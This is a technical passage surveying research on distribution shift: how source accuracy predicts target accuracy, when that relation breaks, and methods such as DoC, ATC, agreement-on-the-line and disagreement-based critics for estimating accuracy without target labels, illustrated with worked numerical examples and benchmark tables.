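The size of the drop could be predicted closely from source accuracy. Taori and colleagues plotted target accuracy against source accuracy, with both axes on a logit scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the range near 0% and 100%. A straight line fitted the ordinary models almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ of 1.00. The $r^2$ was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames.

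Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the study to more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. They used the similar probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Source | Target | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
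| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, another collection | 0.995 | 456 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered objects | Changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size or regularisation, training it for longer or giving it more source data only moved it along the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy. If such a line holds, a practitioner can choose among ordinarily trained models by source accuracy alone. This doesn't extend to all models, since some of Musgrave and colleagues' adapted networks had nearly normal source accuracy but did no better than guessing on the target.

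The linear trend between source and target accuracy has clear exceptions, even with ordinary training. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced the $R^2$ of the linear fit to 0.44. On ImageNet-A, which contains only images that one ResNet-50 had misclassified, the trend bends. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

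### Why ordinary models line up

As with groups A and B, classifiers with the same source error can differ widely in target error if they get different inputs wrong. Ordinarily trained models tend to make mistakes on similar inputs, and Mania and Sra, whose work Miller and colleagues discuss, base an explanation on this. If a better model errs only on inputs that a worse model also gets wrong, and the labelling rule stays the same, the better model can't have higher error on any mixture of inputs.

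Miller and colleagues give a model in which the line is exact in the limit of many dimensions. Two equally common classes have normally distributed inputs with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 has source accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. The shift multiplies the spread by $\gamma$ and moves the mean to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction. Substituting these gives

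$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier lies close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, source accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% correspond to target accuracies of 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8%.

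Under the model, Gaussian noise may also be an exception because it has the same spread in every direction. Real images vary more in some directions than in others, so adding the noise changes the shape of their distribution. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

When models' source and target accuracies fall on a line, target accuracy is predictable from source accuracy even though it is clearly lower. Divergence bounds don't capture this because they limit the gap between the two accuracies, so they make target accuracy predictable only when the two are nearly equal. Finding the line's slope requires target labels, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a similar pattern in how often models agree with each other, which can be measured without them.

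### Effective robustness

A method that raises target accuracy may simply have produced a better source model. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the target accuracy above the line:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_T(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_S(f))$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the target accuracy that the line predicts for a source accuracy of $x$. In the model above, a classifier with 95% source accuracy and 90% target accuracy has an effective robustness of 2.5 points. A classifier with 99% source accuracy and 92% target accuracy has an effective robustness of −2.8 points, although it is the better choice for the target.

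Effective robustness therefore isn't enough to make a method useful. Networks trained to resist deliberately perturbed images (adversarial training) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 models had target accuracy 8.5 points lower than ordinary ones, because they had lost so much accuracy overall. Taori and colleagues call this difference in target accuracy relative robustness, and they recommend looking for gains in both effective and relative robustness.

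Most of the 86 models that used a special robustness technique stayed close to the line on natural shifts. Robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Training on larger and more diverse data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains varied. On ImageNetV2, a model trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. A model trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had 1.1 points, but another trained on the same collection had −0.23. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, extra data brought gains of up to 29.1 points.

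### Generalisation or coverage

It is unclear whether broad pretraining helps a model generalize to new domains or just includes those domains in its training data. Paintings and sculptures are common on the web, so a training set of web images probably contains many of them. If so, the model's success on ImageNet-R comes partly from support overlap, because the target is no longer outside the training distribution.

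Miller and colleagues' theory allows for this. Their line depends on the classifier being independent of the shift direction $\Delta$, and they point out that pretraining data may contain information about $\Delta$. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises a related objection to benchmarks, that the standard definition of domain generalisation doesn't address pretrained weights, which may leak information about the test domain.

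The diversity of training data seems to matter more than its quantity. When Taori and colleagues trained on subsets of ImageNet, with as little as 1/32 of the images per class or 1/8 of the classes, accuracy changed but effective robustness, the target accuracy beyond what source accuracy predicts, didn't. More data of the same kind changes target accuracy about as much as the change in source accuracy predicts, but a different kind of data can alter that relationship.

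Pretraining doesn't always have this effect. Miller and colleagues found that fine-tuned ImageNet models stayed on the original line for satellite images and for new versions of CIFAR-10, where they gained target accuracy by becoming better source models. On wildlife photographs, the models followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that a network learns from ImageNet's varied viewpoints to recognise animals from unfamiliar camera angles. This would help less with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

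Fine-tuning on the source can also remove some of the benefit. ImageNet models with no CIFAR-10 training had a smaller accuracy gap between the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets than fine-tuned models did. The remaining gap suggests that the new images are also somewhat harder for current methods.

Which explanation is right matters to a hospital with a new type of scanner. If accuracy improves only because the pretraining data covers similar targets, the hospital has no reason to expect good performance on its own scans. The distinction may not matter to a user whose target resembles the pretraining data.

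### Transfer between domains that stay apart

Pretraining can also improve target accuracy without making source and target features similar. Shen, Jones and colleagues studied contrastive pretraining on unlabelled images from both domains in *Connect, Not Collapse* (2022). The method makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give the copies similar features and randomly chosen images different ones. The network then learns the task from labelled source images alone.

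On several image benchmarks, this did as well as or better than strong adaptation methods, including ones based on DANN, but the domains remained easy to tell apart. On DomainNet, a classifier trained to distinguish two domains had an error rate of 8% with contrastive features and 14% with DANN's. The error rate for distinguishing two classes from contrastive features was similar, at 7%. These features should have done worse than DANN's if transfer required matching the domains.

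Shen and colleagues explain the result with sketches and photographs of clocks and butterflies, where only the sketches have labels. A small crop of a clock sketch may look like part of a clock photograph, or occasionally like part of a butterfly. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an altered image keeps its class and domain with probability 60%, changes only its domain with 20%, only its class with 15%, and both with 5%. There are three ways to split the four kinds of image evenly with one feature:

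| Feature | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Kept after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | + | − | + | − | 80% |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | 75% |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | 65% |

Contrastive training favours features that stay the same when an image is altered. If the network can learn two such features, it learns class and domain. The domain feature is the same for every sketch, so it can't help separate clock sketches from butterfly sketches. A regularised classifier trained on sketches therefore gives it no weight and uses the class feature, which also works on photographs.

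The method fails if the alterations connect the wrong images. If two of the probabilities are swapped, so that changing only the domain has probability 5% and changing both class and domain has 20%, the mixed feature stays the same 80% of the time and the class feature 65%. The network therefore learns the domain and mixed features. A classifier trained on sketches then uses the mixed feature and misclassifies every photograph, as in the example of Zhao and colleagues. The condition for success is that altering an image is most likely to change neither class nor domain and least likely to change both.

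There is good evidence that these connections affect target accuracy. Shen and colleagues estimated them for pairs of DomainNet domains, and the estimates explained 78% of the variation in target accuracy. Choosing pretraining images to weaken the helpful connections cut target accuracy by 4 to 16 points compared with random subsets of the same size. But estimating the connections requires knowing the classes of target images, so a learner without target labels can't check the condition and has to assume it, as with a small joint error $\lambda$.

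### When better source models do worse

Low source error can come from features that are misleading on the target. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such cases in the tissue slides, where Miller and colleagues had found no clear trend. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting points and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, longer training raised source accuracy slightly and lowered target accuracy.

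Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies and made the pattern much clearer. Target accuracy rose with source accuracy up to a point and then fell. On five further datasets, they used standard training methods without this penalty and found inverse patterns on four, to different extents.

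They argue that earlier studies missed these patterns because of how those studies sampled models. The falling trends became a vertical line when they plotted only models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together. Comparing many architectures may not help, since different architectures often rely on similar features. Where target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises, choosing a model by source accuracy will miss the best one for the target, so this common benchmark practice can hide the trade-off.

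Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels can make the correlation between source and target accuracy negative. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. When they also corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained until the networks fitted every example, the networks with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. Without the wrong labels, the correlation was positive. It was weaker but still positive when the networks didn't fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

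To fit a wrong label, a network has to use some feature that sets that example apart, often one unrelated to the task. Each such feature may have little effect on the source data, where their contributions partly cancel. Suppose the useful features contribute 1 to the score of a positive case, and the classifier puts a weight of 0.05 on each of 100 irrelevant features. If these are independent and standard normal, their total contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the error on positive cases is 2.3%. If a shift lowers each irrelevant feature by 0.5, the average score falls from 1 to −1.5 and the error rises to 99.9%. With 25 irrelevant features, the error after the same shift would be 6.7%.

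More data can make this worse, because it adds more wrong labels for the classifier to fit. In the linear simulations of Sanyal and colleagues, adding noisy data kept improving source accuracy while target accuracy fell. However, their theorem applies only when the shift pushes against the classifier's weights on the irrelevant features. The effects of a shift in a random direction, as in the model of Miller and colleagues, would mostly cancel out.

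### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most leading benchmarks are poor tests of whether it helps to avoid spurious features, whose relation to the label is unstable. A good test must include a shift that makes the spurious feature harmful. They derive conditions for such a test and show that, when these hold, source and target accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most leading benchmarks do show this correlation, known as accuracy on the line, and some researchers take it as evidence that spurious features rarely cause trouble in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues attribute it to the design of the benchmarks.

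In the coloured digits, for example, if colour agrees with the label in 80% of target images, the relation is weaker than its training average of 85%, but a rule based on colour still beats one based on shape, which is right 75% of the time. Avoiding colour improves accuracy only if agreement falls below 75%. A benchmark with 80% agreement would rank ERM first but would not show how the methods perform at 10%. This casts doubt on how much we can conclude from ERM's strong results in the tests of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, at least about methods meant to remove spurious features.

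The argument doesn't show that harmful shifts are common, and if most real shifts are mild, ERM may still be the sensible choice. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. They searched standard target datasets for groups of related examples on which models with higher source accuracy did worse, and some of the groups they found contained more than half of the target data. Because they were looking for such failures, the results don't show how often a user would meet them, but they do show that a positive average can hide large groups on which a better source model does worse.

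Benchmarks designed around spurious features have problems too. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) proposes three requirements for such benchmarks: ERM should do much worse on some groups than others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with similar difficulties should rank methods similarly. ImageNetBG, a popular benchmark, met none of them. The best method on Waterbirds, which pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

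Specialised methods can beat ERM by a wide margin when the shift is harmful. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that, with very little unlabelled target data, its method improved accuracy over ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. The method doesn't try to match the input distributions. Most of the existing adaptation methods in the paper's experiments generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM. On Waterbirds, matching the input distributions can align the misleading backgrounds instead of the birds.

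### Large pretrained models

In the Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises a growing tendency to assume that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Recent results on language models support this criticism without favouring alignment. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that use language models to detect malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between performance on familiar datasets and on the one left out was 8.4 points.

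The seven standard remedies tested in the paper, six on Llama and one on the larger Gemma-3-27B, changed accuracy on the left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. For DANN, no setting both improved average accuracy and gave stable results across random starting points, although the search was not exhaustive. Subspace projection, which removes feature directions that identify the dataset, did worst. Those directions overlapped with the ones that signal a malicious prompt, so removing them also removed information the classifier needed.

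## Predicting target accuracy without target labels, 2020-2026

Whatever training method a hospital uses, it needs to know how accurate its model will be on images from the new scanner. Since 2020, researchers have tried to predict a fixed model's target accuracy from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. This task directly tests discrepancy measures, because a useful measure should predict how far accuracy will drop.

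### Distances between feature distributions

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, predicted accuracy from the distance between source and target features. To get enough examples, they made their own shifts. They took held-out source images, replaced the backgrounds and applied random changes such as rotation and brightness. This gave 3,000 altered datasets of digits and 1,600 of photographs, all with known labels. For each one they computed the Fréchet distance from the training data's features:

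$$\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(C_S+C_T-2(C_SC_T)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the average feature vectors, and $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices. Across the altered datasets, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91. Deng and Zheng fitted a line to these points and used it to predict accuracy on real datasets. They also trained a small neural network that took the means, covariances and distance as input.

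| Target | True accuracy | Line, distance only | Network, distance and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

Caltech shows why distance alone is not enough to predict accuracy. Its photographs have plain backgrounds, which puts them far from the cluttered training images but also makes the objects easier to recognise. The line therefore predicts low accuracy on Caltech, even though it is the easiest of the three photograph collections.

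Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, ran a harder test with 12 kinds of ImageNet model. They fitted each predictor on one set of synthetic corruptions, such as blur and noise, and then tested it on other corruptions and on natural shifts. On the other corruptions, the Fréchet distance predicted accuracy well, with an average error of 3.9 percentage points. On natural shifts such as sketches and video frames, the model's own average confidence was a better predictor than any distance, with an error of 9.2 points compared with 10 for MMD, the best distance. Distances based on a domain classifier did little better than assuming no drop in accuracy, which gives an error of 23 points.

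This is strong evidence against using these distances to predict accuracy in practice, although part of the failure may come from fitting the predictors only on corruptions. A more basic problem is that a distance doesn't show whether the data moved in a direction that affects the classifier.

Suppose a classifier separates two equally common classes using two features. In the source, the features are normally distributed around $(-2,0)$ for negative cases and $(2,0)$ for positive ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The classifier predicts "positive" when the first feature is above zero, and its accuracy is 97.7%. In one target, the second feature is 2 higher for every case, and in another, the first feature is 2 higher. Both targets have a Fréchet distance of 4 from the source. Accuracy stays at 97.7% when the second feature shifts, but falls to 75% when the first does,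 because half of the negative cases are then on the wrong side of the boundary.

### Confidence

A model's outputs do depend on the direction of the shift. Let $c(x)$ be the highest probability that the model gives to any class, and let $\bar c_S$ and $\bar c_T$ be its averages over the two domains. Networks are often overconfident, so $\bar c_T$ by itself tends to be too high. Guillory and colleagues instead use the difference of confidences (DoC), which subtracts the fall in confidence from the source accuracy:

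$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_T=\text{acc}_S-(\bar c_S-\bar c_T)$$

Target accuracy can be estimated by subtracting the fall in average confidence from source accuracy. If source accuracy is 90% and average confidence falls from 93% on the source to 85% on the target, the estimate is 82%. This is right when the model is overconfident by the same amount in both domains. On natural shifts, the estimate had an average error of 7.2 percentage points. Using a line fitted on corrupted data to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence reduced the error to 5.0 points.

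DoC fails when a model is confidently wrong, most clearly on ImageNet-A, a collection of misclassified images. Accuracy there was 87 points lower on average, and even the fitted version of DoC was off by 39 points.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count low-confidence inputs instead of averaging. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), finds the threshold $t$ at which the share of source inputs below it equals the source error. The share of target inputs below the same threshold is then the estimate of target error:

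$$\Pr\nolimits_S[c(x)<t]=R_S(h),\qquad \widehat R_T(h)=\Pr\nolimits_T[c(x)<t]$$

For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 held-out source images right. If its confidence is below 0.7 on exactly 100 of the 1,000, then $t=0.7$. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 250 of 1,000 target images, the predicted accuracy is 75%. ATC matches the number of low-confidence source images to the number of mistakes, even if they are different images. Its prediction is correct only if the two numbers also match on the target.

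The table gives average errors in percentage points. ATC here uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which usually worked slightly better than $c(x)$. The method in the third column estimates error from how often two networks with different random seeds disagree on the target.

| Shift | DoC | Two networks' disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new test images | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
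| ImageNet, natural shifts | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, other digit collections | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living-17, same kinds within each class | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds within each class | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was clearly the best of these methods, but all of them did much worse when the target contained new kinds of animal within the familiar classes.

Garg and colleagues also describe a simple setting in which ATC is exact. Suppose, with invented figures, that a useful feature adds between 0 and 4 points to the score of the correct class, with every value equally likely. A misleading feature adds 1 point in 90% of source cases and subtracts 1 point in the other 10%. The classifier is wrong when the total is negative, which happens in a quarter of the cases where the misleading feature subtracts, so source error is 2.5%. The threshold that matches this error is an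 absolute score of 0.5. If the misleading feature subtracts in 80% of target cases, the true error and the ATC estimate are both 20%.

If the useful feature is also weaker in the target and contributes only between 0 and 1 point, the classifier is wrong in every case where the misleading feature subtracts, so its error is 80%. Only half of those cases have a score within 0.5 of zero, so ATC estimates an error of 40%.

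For the target that moved right in the two-feature example, DoC predicts about 94% accuracy and ATC about 92%, but the true accuracy is 75%. Both overestimate because many of the misclassified cases now lie well past the boundary, where the classifier is confident. For the target that moved up, both correctly predict no change.

No such method can work for every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be identified only if the assumptions about the shift also determine the target's label probabilities given the inputs. In the earlier cough example, a detector that always outputs "no pneumonia" has an error rate of 5% under label shift and about 0.1% under covariate shift, and an estimator given only the coughs cannot distinguish the two cases.

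### Agreement between networks

Where source and target accuracies fall on a line, Baek, Jiang and colleagues show in *Agreement-on-the-Line* how to find that line without target labels. Write $\text{agr}(h,h')$ for the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer, and $q$ for the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$. The agreement rates then fall on a line too, and the two lines nearly coincide:

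$$q(\text{acc}_T(h))\approx a\,q(\text{acc}_S(h))+b,\qquad q(\text{agr}_T(h,h'))\approx a\,q(\text{agr}_S(h,h'))+b$$

A user can therefore find $a$ and $b$ from unlabelled data and use them to predict a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. For example, on CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement rates give $a=0.870$ and $b=-0.239$. For a network with 90% source accuracy, these values predict 81.0% accuracy on the foggy images, while the line through the true accuracies predicts 80.0%.

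A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others. Combining the two equations for a pair gives

$$\frac{q(\text{acc}_T(h))+q(\text{acc}_T(h'))}{2}=q(\text{agr}_T(h,h'))+a\left(\frac{q(\text{acc}_S(h))+q(\text{acc}_S(h'))}{2}-q(\text{agr}_S(h,h'))\right)$$

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured without target labels. Three or more networks give enough pairs to solve for each network's target accuracy. Saved checkpoints from a single training run can serve as the set of networks, with an average error of 2.2 points on a new CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

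With independently trained networks, the estimation error was at most about 2 points on seven of the eight shifts where agreement fell on a line, and 3.9 points on the eighth. On tissue slides and wildlife photographs, where neither accuracy nor agreement fell on a line, the error was about 5 points, compared with about 12 for ATC. Unlike confidence methods, this one lets users plot the agreement rates and check whether they form a line before trusting the estimate.

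This check is useful but is not a guarantee. The match between the two lines has been observed for neural networks, and it fails for other models such as random forests and nearest neighbours. The method also misses errors that all the networks share. In the two-feature example, two classifiers with boundaries just to either side of zero disagree about 3.7 times as often on the target that moved right as on the source, while the error of each rises elevenfold.

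### Comparison with domain-invariant models

Chuang and colleagues estimate error by comparing the model with a set of check models, $\mathcal P$, trained to have low source error and matching features. The check models stand in for the missing target labels. By the triangle inequality,

$$R_T(h)\le\max_{f\in\mathcal P}\Pr\nolimits_T[h\ne f]+\min_{f\in\mathcal P}R_T(f)$$

A learner can estimate the first term by searching for the check model that disagrees most with $h$ on unlabelled target inputs. The second term is the target error of the best check model, so the method assumes that at least one check model does well on the target. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation with Domain-Invariant Predictors* (ICML, 2020), the abstract of a talk on this approach, suggests using it to select models and to decide when to stop training.

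In Zhao and colleagues' example, the estimate reveals the reversed labels only if $\mathcal P$ contains both a model that shifts the target and one that folds it. If $\mathcal P$ contains only models that shift the target, their predictions all agree and the estimated error is zero, even though every target prediction is wrong.

### A critic trained to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for a single classifier that makes the model look as bad as the data allow. For any two classifiers, the disagreement discrepancy is

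$$\Delta(h,h')=\Pr\nolimits_T[h\ne h']-\Pr\nolimits_S[h\ne h']$$

If one rule $y^*$ labels both domains, a classifier $h$ makes an error exactly when it disagrees with $y^*$. Its target error is therefore $R_T(h)=R_S(h)+\Delta(h,y^*)$, where $R_S(h)$ is its source error and $\Delta(h,y^*)$ is its rate of disagreement with $y^*$ on the target minus the rate on the source. Because the learner doesn't know $y^*$ on the target, Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic $\bar h$ to agree with $h$ on the source and disagree with it on the target, and use $\Delta(h,\bar h)$ in place of $\Delta(h,y^*)$.

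On source inputs, the critic minimises the usual classification loss with the model's predictions as labels. On target inputs, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{\log 2}\log\Big(1+\exp\Big(s_y-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne y}s_j\Big)\Big)$$

where $y$ is the class that $h$ predicts, $s_j$ is the critic's score for class $j$, and $k$ is the number of classes. The loss falls as the critic scores the model's answer lower than the alternatives. With $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples, the bound is then

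$$R_T(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,\bar h)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The largest possible $\Delta(h,h')$ is the disparity discrepancy of Zhang and colleagues. Rosenfeld and Garg make the bound usable by adding the assumption that the critic they find has at least as large a discrepancy as the true rule, $\Delta(h,y^*)\le\Delta(h,\bar h)$. The bound then doesn't have to allow for every classifier in the class at once. With 5,000 examples per domain and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 3.9 percentage points, far less than the sampling term in the 2010 theorem.

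The bound is only "almost" provable because checking this assumption would require target labels. The argument for it is that the critic is trained to pick labels that make a particular model fail, while the true labels don't depend on the model. That is reasonable as long as the critic is flexible enough and its inputs still contain the information that matters for the labels.

The drawback of this caution is that the critic can't distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones. In the two-feature example, the classifier's true error is 2.3% on the target that moved up and 25% on the target that moved right, but the bounds on error are at least 28% and 27%. The first bound follows from a linear critic that predicts "positive" when the two features sum to more than −1, which disagrees with the classifier on 38% of the target and 12% of the source. The second follows from a critic that always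 predicts "negative", which disagrees on 75% of the target and 50% of the source.

### Taking overlap into account

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu) addresses one cause of this pessimism. Where source and target inputs overlap, the objective trains the critic both to agree and to disagree with the model, and the critic often disagrees too much. Mishra and Liu train a domain classifier and multiply each target input's disagreement loss by the estimated probability that the input came from the target. An input equally likely to have come from either domain therefore gets half weight. This adds the assumption that, in the overlapping region, the model disagrees with the true rule no more on the target than on the source.

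The comparison covered ten image datasets and one text dataset. A prediction is safe if it is no higher than the true accuracy. The critics used either the network's features or its final class scores as inputs.

| Method | Average error | Safe predictions | Average error, adversarial features | Safe predictions, adversarial features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.3 points | 20% |
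| Critic on features | 28.4 points | 100% | 18.9 points | 100% |
| Critic on class scores | 15.3 points | 99% | 8.8 points | 75% |
| Overlap-aware critic on class scores | 11.9 points | 93% | 7.4 points | 73% |

ATC's estimates are the closest to true accuracy on ordinary features, but they are too high about 70% of the time. A hospital that wants to avoid overestimating accuracy would prefer one of the critics. The overlap-aware version is more accurate than the original but slightly more likely to overestimate. With $\delta=0.01$, only about 1% of its predictions should be too high if its assumptions hold, but 7% were.

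The last two columns cover networks trained with DANN or a related method, where both critics on class scores gave overly optimistic results about a quarter of the time. Mishra and Liu explain that alignment can remove information about the target, which makes the domains seem to overlap more than they should. In the extreme case, Zhao's example of reversed labels, the features match exactly, so no critic that uses them can disagree with the model more often on the target than on the source, and the discrepancy is zero. DoC, ATC and agreement between classifiers built on these features also predict no drop in accuracy, because their inputs have the same distribution in both domains. All of these methods can therefore miss harm that alignment causes.

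### ODP-Bench

Most papers on accuracy prediction rely heavily on synthetic corruptions. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models, covering changes in style, background, camera location and demographic group as well as synthetic corruptions. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true target accuracies. A method gets a correlation of 1 if it puts the models in exactly the right order, even if it overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points.

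None of the ten methods measures a distance between source and target features, so the study by Guillory and colleagues remains the more direct evidence on such distances. The closest method is confidence optimal transport (COT), which measures the distance between the distributions of predicted target labels and true source labels. A variant, COTT, applies a threshold to the transport costs. The table shows average correlations for each of these two methods and three others. DoC here means only the change in confidence, without the source accuracy.

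| Method | Synthetic corruptions (4 datasets) | All other shifts (25 datasets) | Single groups (3 of the 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Agreement | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| DoC | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| COT | 0.76 | 0.29 | −0.89 |
| COTT | 0.91 | 0.54 | −0.85 |

Every method in the table did worse on the other shifts than on corruptions. The size of the shift doesn't fully explain this. NICO++, where the backgrounds change a great deal, was one of the easiest datasets, with nine of the ten methods above 0.7. Yu and colleagues suggest that its inputs change much more than the relationship between inputs and labels. On tissue slides from new hospitals, agreement had a correlation of −0.64, so choosing the model it ranked highest would have been worse than choosing at random.

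In the last column, each target consists of a single group on which models tend to fail. In CelebA, the face dataset, the task is to recognise blond hair and the group is blond men. Few men in the training data are blond, so networks learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label these men "not blond". Confidence is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy. COT does even worse because it assumes that label frequencies barely change. Everyone in this target is blond, so the better a model is, the further its predictions are from the source's mix of labels, and the lower COT ranks it. Several methods worked well again when Yu and colleagues tested single classes from PACS, which doesn't have such a strong misleading association.

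Results also depend on which models a study compares. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, favour a score that is high when predictions are both confident and spread over many classes. It is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $P$ of predicted probabilities for $n$ inputs and $k$ classes, scaled to be at most 1:

$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

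For ranking ImageNet models on ImageNetV2, Deng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 for the nuclear norm, while Yu and colleagues report 0.26 with a different collection of models. ATC had a correlation of 0.99 in both studies. The nuclear norm also became less reliable when Deng and colleagues made some classes much rarer than others, since a good model's predictions should then be concentrated on the common classes.
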